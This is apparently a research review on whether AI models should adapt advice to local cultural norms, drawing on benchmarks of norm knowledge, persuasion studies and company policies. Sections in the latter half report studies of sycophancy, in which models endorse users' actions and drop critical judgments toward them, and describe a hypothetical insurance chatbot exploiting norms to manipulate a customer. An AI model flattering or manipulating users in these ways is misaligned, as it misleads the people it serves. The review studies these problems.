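Inferring the user's place saves them from answering a question, but the clues are unreliable. People write in English, Arabic and Spanish in many countries, a phone may be in a country its owner is only visiting, and a surname may reflect where someone's grandparents lived. A Canadian with an Indonesian name could reasonably resent getting advice meant for Jakarta. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in models' answers, Dhingra (2026) describes this as a trade-off between personalisation and stereotyping. A model can help the user correct a wrong guess by beginning its answer with "Since you mentioned Jakarta".

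Describing several countries' norms helps someone hosting guests from those countries, but a host in a hurry still has to work out what to do. The model also has to choose which countries to include, and it may pick the ones it mentions most often, such as Japan and the United States.

When a user asks whether to open a guest's gift right away, a short conditional answer is probably best, such as "Wait if your guest is Indonesian, and open it now if your guest is American." Existing benchmarks may undervalue such answers. The judges in CultureLens, for instance, gave some advice only partial credit because it mentioned the local custom as one possibility among several.

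### The case for adapting, and the case against

The simplest argument for following local norms is that people ask about manners to get along with those around them. Advice that works in Ohio is of little use to a guest in Jakarta if it embarrasses them. Following local norms would also serve users more equally, since an American can get suitable advice without naming a country, while a Thai user has to know to name theirs. A model that doesn't adapt still applies some country's norms, so it isn't neutral.

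One argument against adapting is that models are often wrong about other countries. The four models in the 90-society study missed almost all of the differences in everyday norms between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, so adapting to either country would have been largely guesswork. This objection should weaken as models improve.

Two other objections would apply even if a model knew every country's majority norm. First, many users don't belong to the majority or don't agree with it. Second, a model that keeps repeating a norm may help preserve it. People follow norms partly because they expect others to, and those expectations can be wrong, as when the landlords misjudged one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. A model that had learned the supposed norm would have confirmed their mistaken belief.

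A fixed default doesn't solve either problem. American advice may happen to suit an Indonesian who dislikes a local custom, but she won't learn from it how her neighbours will react if she ignores the custom. The objections are good reasons not to present the majority's norm as an instruction, but much weaker reasons not to tell users what the norm is and how widely people accept it.

### Norms within one country

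Even a correct guess at the country may not identify the norm. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) compiles 1,699 Iranian norms for 197 settings, including mosques, streets and weddings. Claude drafted most of them, and three Iranians edited them and labelled each behaviour expected, normal (tolerated but not necessarily common) or taboo.

For 522 of the norms, the dataset also specifies who is acting. Teachers may use a phone in class, but for students it is taboo. Singing loudly and dancing in a bazaar is normal for men and taboo for women. A model couldn't answer a question about either norm from the user's location in Iran alone.

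The three annotators sometimes disagreed, although all were Muslim university students living abroad. Their agreement was .76 for taboo behaviour and .38 for behaviour that is merely normal, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Iranians of different ages, regions and religions would probably disagree more.

GPT-4o also had trouble with this middle category. When the English prompt mentioned Iran, its F1 score was .79 for expected behaviour, .81 for taboo behaviour and .19 for normal behaviour. Some of the failure must come from how vague the category is. But a model that can't recognise what people merely tolerate will tend to treat optional behaviour as required or taboo, and so allow users less freedom than their own society does.

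The question in the paper's title shows how hard it can be to score advice. GPT-4o answered in Persian that the user could introduce her partner to her grandmother, but should consider how her grandmother would react and make sure that both of them were comfortable. Saffari and colleagues treat this as a mistake because introducing an unmarried partner to one's family is taboo in Iran, particularly for women. The answer does omit the taboo, which is what the user most needs to know about. But a flat no would also be poor advice, because the user knows her grandmother and the model has no information about her. It would be better to tell the user that many Iranian families would disapprove, and then help her decide.

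### When a norm conflicts with a preference

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested what models do when someone would rather not follow a local norm. Their benchmark, PACT, starts from 6,640 scenarios, 2,633 from NormAd and 4,007 from CultureAtlas, a Wikipedia-based collection separate from the Cultural Atlas. Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country is the setting. In one, a visitor from Niger has eaten at an American restaurant and can either tip 15% to 20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar.

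GPT-4o made up the preferences. The researchers then varied the actor's country and both people's age and gender, which gave 48 versions of each scenario and 318,720 in total. They report removing scenarios that another model flagged as faulty, but the total is exactly 48 times the number of source scenarios, so it seems they removed none.

The prompt also states whether only the actor, only the receiver, or both would rather ignore the norm. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The table shows how often six models allowed the preference.

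| Model | CultureAtlas scenarios | NormAd scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The exact rates are doubtful, because the two identical figures for GPT look like a copying error and the paper elsewhere gives rates of up to 38% for GPT and 78% for Llama. But Llama and GPT are the most permissive models throughout, and Mistral almost always follows the norm. In one scenario, a dinner guest in South Korea is offered a cigarette and can smoke with the group or politely decline. Llama let the guest decline in 97% of cases and Qwen in all of them, while Mistral never did.

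Models most often set a norm aside when both people wanted to. Larger versions of the five open models allowed the preference in 1.9% of cases when only the actor wanted it, 8.7% when only the receiver did, and 26.2% when both did. They therefore upheld the norm about three quarters of the time when neither person wanted to follow it. That can make sense if others have a stake, as when a couple in China would like to plan their wedding without their families. It makes less sense if the norm is a courtesy meant to benefit the host and the host would rather skip it.

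The reason for the preference made little difference. Models allowed 23.5% of preferences based on serious concerns such as health, safety or privacy, and 24.4% of those based on minor convenience. These categories are rough because they come from a keyword sort. Serious concerns may also come up more often in scenarios where the norm is stricter.

### More freedom for Australians than for Pakistanis

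Models gave people more latitude in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. On average, models allowed the preference 2.7% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the country. Llama was most permissive for Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least permissive for Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Age and gender had much smaller effects. Models also gave foreigners slightly more latitude than locals.

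If this also holds for ordinary advice, a Pakistani who dislikes a custom will get less support than an Australian who does. Naming the country would then replace one inequality with another, because the user would no longer get American advice but might face more pressure to conform than an American would.

Norms may be stricter in some of these countries, so the pattern isn't necessarily a bias. The scenarios also differ by country. One set in Afghanistan is about covering one's hair, while the American example is about a tip. To test whether the models treat countries unequally, researchers would have to use the same norm and preference in every country.

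Instruction tuning moved the models in different directions. Compared with their base versions, Llama became much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more willing, while Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo became more inclined to follow the norm. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to favor the user's wishes, while training for appropriateness leads them to favor norms. They base this on the developers' brief descriptions of their models, which can't establish the cause.

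The forced choice is also a limitation, because a real guest could decline the cigarette and stay at the table, but the models had no such option. The small open models were also sensitive to the order of the answers. In a separate check, OLMo chose the norm 42% of the time when it came first and 88% when it came second. The main test randomised the order, which keeps it from biasing the averages, but answers that change this much with order hardly reflect a settled view about norms and preferences.

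### How far people agree about their own country

Borah and colleagues also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read seven scenarios, set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one, and said what they would do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group that chose the more popular option, so an even split scores 50%.

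| Setting | Would follow the norm themselves | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 88–89% |

People agreed least about their own country, and in a third of those cases they would have followed the preference. They presumably know the exceptions at home, such as which hosts don't mind. A model that always enforces the documented norm therefore treats a country the way participants from other countries did.

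The agreement could simply come from the instructions, though, which told participants that one choice followed the local expectation and the other the actor's preference. Someone who knew nothing about the country had little else to go on, so participants would agree even without knowing its norms. Small groups also inflate the measure. Some of the paper's examples have an agreement of 66.7%, which suggests groups of about three people, and in a group of three at least two always agree.

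The researchers put the same questions to the models, with and without personas that matched the participants, and checked whether a model's answers varied more across personas on the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation was .24, for GPT-5.4 mini. That model also matched the majority's choice most often, so a model can predict what most people would do without predicting how many would disagree. Part of the low correlation may be noise, because at most a few dozen people judged each scenario. But the models also varied too little across personas, giving the same answer 96.4% of the time about what was appropriate and 90.7% of the time about what they would do.

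GPT and Llama, the most permissive models in the main test, still favored the norm more than people did. Without a persona, GPT chose personal preference for itself in 13.6% of cases, while participants' rates ranged from 22.9% in the United States to 42.1% in Brazil. Indians chose it about as often as Americans and Britons, at 23.9%. These figures include scenarios set abroad, so they don't directly contradict the models' stricter treatment of South Asia, but they don't support the idea that Indians care less about personal preference.

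### Conventions and contested moral rules

A possible compromise is for a model to follow local custom on conventions but not on contested moral rules. Waiting to open a present barely inconveniences the host, so a model can tell her to wait. A rule about whom a woman may introduce to her family restricts her, so a model should explain the rule and leave the decision to her.

This works for clear cases, but some of PACT's scenarios involve both convention and morality. At a private sauna in Finland, guests customarily go in without a swimsuit or towel. The host sees this as a convention, but a guest whose religion requires modesty sees it as a moral matter. Smoking with the group in South Korea is a matter of etiquette that also affects the guest's health. Tipping in the United States is a custom, but a diner who ignores it leaves the waiter with less money.

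A more useful question may be who bears the burden of following the norm and who faces the consequences of breaking it. If following it is easy for the user, the model can recommend it. If it is a heavy burden on the user, the model can explain how people are likely to react and suggest a graceful way to decline. If the burden falls on someone else, as when a father asks how to make his daughter obey a dress code, the user's willingness to follow the norm doesn't settle whether the model should recommend it, because the daughter has no say in the conversation.

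This test also has a weakness, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A devout host may feel that a guest's uncovered hair does real harm, and a model's answer that leaves this out favors the view of people who see no harm in it.

Leaving contested rules out of the answer would not be neutral either. Saffari and colleagues mention that a woman in Iran needs her father's permission to marry. A woman planning a wedding there needs to know this, whatever she or the model's developer thinks of it. The statement is true wherever she lives, and the model can make it without telling her that she ought to obey the rule.

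### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

OpenAI's policy draws much the same distinction between describing a norm and endorsing it. According to its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model should generally answer moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives without taking a stance. However, it should clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

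One example in OpenAI's policy concerns jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI approves of an answer that explains why communities value them and mentions that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. It rejects as judgmental an answer suggesting that modern courts should replace them. The policy is clear about slavery and about respect for institutions, but it gives less guidance on rules in between, such as dress codes. For those rules, presenting perspectives without taking a stance may not satisfy a user who wants practical advice.

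When a request is unclear, OpenAI wants models to give a robust answer or a safe guess, and to state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. This allows most of the approaches to the host's question. But OpenAI also wants models to avoid unnecessary questions and to assume that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being". That assumption is harmless when nearly everyone wants the same thing, but it doesn't help with the gift, because reasonable people in Ohio and Jakarta handle gifts differently. A model that looks for an average person may fall back on its default norms.

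These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and models' capabilities, and none is specifically about culture.

OpenAI is also adapting its products to particular countries, including a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says the company wants AI to reflect local norms and values. In ChatGPT, however, localisation may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". Telling a host in Jakarta to wait and one in Ohio to go ahead seems compatible with this, since the facts about both customs stay the same.

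Tone and substance are harder to separate than they first appear. Claude's warmer tone in Hindi could make a plan seem better than it would in Russian, even if the facts were the same.

Anthropic states its aims more generally. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. They hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy" (quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). A culturally savvy adviser would know that Indonesian hosts wait, but the phrase doesn't settle whether Claude should assume the user is in Indonesia, or how far it should support someone who dislikes a local rule.

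### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making models serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three forms of it, which correspond to different ways of handling local norms.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable to express.
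- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as that of an Indonesian host.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a given population.

OpenAI's policy on moral questions is close to Overton pluralism, and so is describing several customs to the host. Under this approach, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and developers in one country may apply their own society's standard. Following a stated or inferred locale is a form of steerable pluralism. It gives the user a definite answer, but if the model goes by country alone, it treats everyone there as holding the majority's view.

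Distributional pluralism suits a model that simulates survey respondents, but it is a poor rule for advising individuals. If 70% of hosts in a country wait to open presents, a model that followed the rule literally would tell 70% of users to wait and 30% to open them right away, whatever their guests expected. Dhingra notes that current models tend instead to put several views into one answer and give much the same answer each time.

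When giving advice, a model can describe the distribution in words. It could tell the host that most people there would wait, that a sizeable minority would not, and that the guest's age or religion might make a difference. This would be more useful than a bare rule or a list of countries, and it would acknowledge people who don't follow the majority. But the model would need to know which customs people in a country disagree about, and the models tested on PACT were poor at identifying these.

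## When does following local norms become manipulation?

An insurance company's chatbot in Jakarta could follow local norms by gently telling a customer that her policy doesn't cover floods. It could also exploit those norms to sell her a more expensive policy she may not need, by saying that all her neighbours have bought one and that her parents would be embarrassed if she didn't.

False claims about local norms can also mislead a model. For example, a model that reads on a web page that Indonesians open presents as soon as they receive them may repeat this mistake to a host. Better knowledge of local customs would make a model more capable of manipulating people, and experiments suggest that this knowledge alone wouldn't stop false claims from misleading it.

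### Mimicry and profiling

Rao and colleagues built NormAd to measure how well models adapt to local norms, but they also warn that users may see heavy adaptation as manipulative mimicry, especially if it looks like a shortcut to acceptance by their group. They would let people state their own cultural values or opt out of some adaptation.

In *Personalisation within bounds* (March 2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues list the risks of models that adapt to individual users, and several also apply to models that adapt to a user's culture. A model may guess people's values from where they live, without their consent. It may confirm what they already believe, or lead them to rely on it too much. Someone may also use it to push people towards a political view or a brand, which Kirk and colleagues consider particularly damaging when people are unaware of the influence. Public chatbots offered little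 personalisation at the time, so the list describes possible harms, not how common they are.

### Assistants that sound like the user

There is little direct evidence on culturally tailored persuasion. The closest experiments changed an AI assistant's voice, dialect or supposed nationality, but none matched the assistant's etiquette to the user's country.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) tested appeals to social norms on 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers saw pictures of chatbot conversations that gave the same advice in four ways. When asked about a vaccination, one chatbot just stated the answer, another reported what 84% of local health workers do, a third passed on what a colleague named Radhika had said, and a fourth cited Health Department guidelines.

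Each worker compared the chatbots in pairs, then read four pieces of advice and said whether she would follow each one. Half of the advice in the study was wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Voice | Comparisons won | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| What most colleagues do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
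| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| Health Department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers liked the colleague's story best and followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They liked the Health Department's voice least, but it was the only one whose wrong advice they mostly rejected. Some said the friendly tone made them agree without thinking, while the official one made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew.

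The workers had also learned the official guidelines, so they could recognise a false one, but they had no way to check a story about a colleague. The results may reflect which claims people can check as much as the appeal of a familiar voice. Either way, claims about what a user's peers do could be a convenient way to manipulate that user. The numbers are small, though, and the workers judged still pictures instead of using a working chatbot.

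Copying a group's way of speaking works less reliably. *Finding A Voice* (2025) reports that matching professionals and clients by characteristics such as ethnicity can improve trust, but that results for matched chatbots are mixed. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang answer hard questions about short videos. An assistant suggested answers in either standard American English or the participant's own variety.

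Speakers of African American English accepted slightly more suggestions from the assistant that used standard English than from the one that imitated their dialect (d = 0.12), and trusted it a little more (d = 0.19). The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 usually counts as small. Speakers of Queer slang trusted the two assistants about equally but felt more connected to the one that used slang (d = 0.23). Some participants in both groups found the imitations disrespectful. GPT-4 produced them, and participants might respond better to more convincing ones.

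Copying an individual's style can backfire too. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept one style or adjusted to theirs at every turn. Participants were less satisfied with the adjusting chatbot (d = 0.35) and rated it as less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suggest that the unexplained shifts made it seem incoherent. Participants who had designed the chatbot's picture reported more rapport, so people may welcome adaptation that they can see and control.

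These results suggest that clumsy mimicry fails, at least among Americans. They are less reassuring about mimicry good enough to go unnoticed, or about other countries. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), humanlike chatbots raised trust among Brazilian participants, but one version lowered it among Japanese participants.

Evidence on persuasion is stronger, but little of it concerns culture. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot that argued against their opinion. Their average support for the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale (d = 0.59). Some of that rise could be ordinary drift towards the middle, because the study had no comparison group that skipped the debate. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American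 and others that it was Chinese. The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust before the chat (d = 0.26) but did not detectably change how far opinions moved.

Tailoring a message to the recipient doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 out-argued people when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies that found little benefit over a strong generic message. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), warmth and references to the user's context, on their own, made an assistant less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven studies comparing models with human persuaders. Their 17,422 participants came mainly from English-speaking countries, where local norms differ least from the models' default.

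### Agreement that users like

A model can also please users by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that online readers had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or a more critical chatbot.

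Participants who got agreeable replies felt more in the right, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined dispute and 1.04 in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they rated the replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Part of the difference may be due to the critical replies making people doubt themselves. But the model's verdict did influence how people judged their own conduct. The effect held whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, so the endorsement seems to have mattered more than the style.

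The human verdicts in the study came largely from Reddit users and advice columnists, and Cheng and colleagues note that these verdicts probably reflect American norms. A woman who puts her parents' wishes before her husband's might be wrong by those norms but right by her neighbours'. A model that tells her she is right isn't necessarily flattering her, though it would be if it judged the same behaviour more harshly in someone else.

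*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of difference. Seven models each responded to 200 online posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, once as a story about a stranger and once as a message from the user. The models dropped between 27.7% and 46.3% of their critical judgments when replying to the user, and they rarely changed in the other direction. A softer tone didn't count as a change if the reply still implied that the user was wrong. Only the stranger version included an instruction to comment on the behaviour, which may explain some of the gap.

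Researchers could use the same method to test cultural accommodation. They could ask a model to assess a stranger's business plan, then have it reply to the plan's owner in Hindi and in Russian, and check whether its verdict stayed the same.

### Telling courtesy from manipulation

Four questions help to distinguish the insurance chatbot's courteous reply from its manipulative one.

| Question | Gentle warning about floods | Pressure to buy |
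|---|---|---|
| Does the substance change, or only the form? | Only the form | The substance, if the claim about the neighbours is false |
| Does the company disclose the adaptation? | It can do so without spoiling the effect | Disclosure would weaken the effect |
| Whose interest does it serve? | The customer's | The company's |
| Would the customer endorse it if she understood it? | Probably | Probably not |

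A model's advice can depend on the place, such as when to open a present, but the model shouldn't judge the same plan differently for Hindi and Russian speakers. Wording can also be so indirect that the reader misses the message. A Thai employee may recognise a hint about errors in his project plan, while a colleague who has just moved to Bangkok hears only praise. The model should choose wording that the particular reader will understand.

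Disclosure is weak protection on its own. In the debate experiment, people knew where the chatbot supposedly came from, and it persuaded them anyway. People also don't usually explain ordinary courtesies, such as choosing a formal pronoun. A setting that users can see and change may be enough for tone, but for a claim like "84% of your colleagues do this", the user needs to know where the figure comes from.

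Serving the user's interest doesn't excuse deception either. A health chatbot that invented the 84% to get a child vaccinated would still be deceiving the health worker. People may also endorse a style that misleads them, as the health workers' preference for the colleague's story suggests. The test is whether they would still want that style after learning how it affects their judgment.

The question about substance probably deserves the most weight, because someone with accurate beliefs is better able to refuse. Researchers can also measure it with methods like that of Li and colleagues. But it misses pressure that uses only true statements. The customer's parents might really be embarrassed, and a chatbot that kept mentioning this to make a sale would still be manipulating her.

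Kirk and colleagues propose dividing responsibility for such rules. Model developers would block illegal content, developers and the companies that build on their models could add further restrictions, and users would set their own preferences within those limits. Under this scheme, a user could choose how formal or indirect a model is, while the developer barred it from inventing norms or changing its assessments to please her.

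### When the prompt states a false norm

A model can pass all four tests and still mislead the user if someone has given it false information. CultureLens (Arif et al.) tested prompts that named the country but stated the opposite of the documented norm, for example that Indonesians open gifts immediately. Only 17.6% of Llama's free-form advice then matched the documented norm, along with 16.2% of Gemma's and 42.9% of Qwen's. On multiple-choice questions, the models picked the right option 29% to 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

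When the prompt stated a false norm, the models often answered incorrectly, even if they could answer correctly from the country's name alone. In those cases, Llama still answered correctly 26.1% of the time, Gemma 23.5% and Qwen 52.2%. Their answers rarely expressed doubt, and between 58% and 85% restated the false norm as fact. The host in Jakarta would therefore read a false statement about Indonesia with no sign that it came from the prompt.

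Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the prompt as they answer. To find out what happens to the models' knowledge, the researchers blocked attention in Llama and Gemma to the words of the false norm and left the rest of the prompt available. The table shows how often the answers then fitted the real norm.

| Could the model answer from the country's name alone? | False norm | Llama | Gemma |
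|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left alone | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Yes | Blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| No | Left alone | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| No | Blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the false norm restored most of the correct answers to questions the models could already answer, but produced few correct answers to other questions. Qwen's design didn't allow this procedure, so the researchers overwrote its internal representation of the norm instead. This raised Qwen's score on the questions it could already answer from 53.3% to 93.4%.

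Blocking a sentence everywhere is almost the same as deleting it from the prompt, so this recovery is not very surprising. But blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73% of the full effect, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86%. Blocking it in a later group of layers did not help. The models also processed true norms at the same depth, so they seem to handle any stated norm in much the same way, with little checking against what they know about the country.

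### A guidebook, a rumour and a doubtful user

How the prompt presented a false norm made a large difference. The table shows how often the models' advice still fitted the real one.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advice from a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| As a plain statement with no source | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| As a rumour | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
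| Ahead of the country's name in the prompt | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| With a doubt added by the user | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen resisted unsourced claims much better than the other models, but that advantage disappeared when the prompt cited a guide. Naming the country didn't help the models catch the error.

Arif and colleagues conclude that models respond to a claim's apparent authority, not its truth. Trusting a guide is often sensible, since a guide is usually more reliable than a rumour. The problem is that the models gave up answers they could otherwise produce, usually without mentioning any conflict. The Indian health workers, by contrast, rejected most false advice given in the Health Department's name because they could compare it with their training.

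The good results with a doubtful user also have two possible explanations. The doubt may have led the models to use information they already had, or they may simply have agreed with the user. All the norms in this comparison were false, so agreeing with the doubt always led towards the right answer. A fairer test would add the same doubt to true norms and check whether the models rejected those too.

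This matters for assistants that search the web before answering, because the text they find comes with an apparent source. A mistaken travel page or a deliberately false guide could mislead them. A user who doesn't know the custom has no reason to express doubt, which might have helped the assistant avoid the error.

### Training a model to resist false norms

Teaching models more about each country made them easier to mislead. Arif and colleagues trained three models on questions that named a country, with answers based on its documented norms. They then trained other copies of the models on a wider mix that also included true norms, values and false norms, with answers that corrected the false norms. The table gives the lowest and highest of the three models' scores on new questions about countries used in the training.

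| Training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6–73.7% | 93.3–95.2% | 16.8–40.8% |
| Country norms | 70.4–78.2% | 99.6–100% | 4.0–15.3% |
| Wider mix with false norms | 70.1–76.8% | 86.9–90.0% | 85.4–92.4% |

Training on country norms alone improved advice when the prompt gave only the country, but it also taught the models to follow whatever norm the prompt stated. Adding false norms to the training reversed that tendency. The improvement carried over to eight countries left out of the training, where the models gave the right advice in 85.9% to 93.4% of cases when the prompt stated a false norm.

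The cost was worse advice when the prompt stated a true norm, with scores 5 to 7 points lower than before training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the norms that a model encounters are false:

break-even share of false norms = loss on true norms ÷ (loss on true norms + gain on false norms)

Llama lost 6.4 points on true norms and gained 68.1 on false ones, so the training reduces its total mistakes if more than about 9% of norms are false (6.4 ÷ 74.5). The threshold is about 7% for Gemma and 9% for Qwen. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but telling someone that her own family's custom doesn't exist may be worse than repeating an error from a travel site.

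The gain is probably smaller outside the benchmark. After the training, the models did better with a false norm in the prompt than with only the country's name, although a false statement shouldn't make them better informed. The false norm may help by indicating which behaviour the question is about. It may also help because every false norm in CultureLens reverses the true one, so a model that detects the falsehood can reverse it to get the right answer. Real errors are seldom exact reversals. If a website gives the wrong number of flowers to bring, knowing that the number is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

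Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained in this way may dismiss people who describe a real custom of their own community. They also found it less likely to follow a genuine request from someone in the situation. If an Indonesian guest asks the host to open the present now, such a model might still tell the host to wait.

A model could reduce this harm by considering who is making the claim and whom it concerns. A user usually knows her own family better than a model does, so the model can accept her claim that her relatives open presents at once but question a website's claim that all Indonesians do. The false norms in CultureLens describe what people in a country generally do, so training on them is unlikely to teach a model to treat these two kinds of claims differently.
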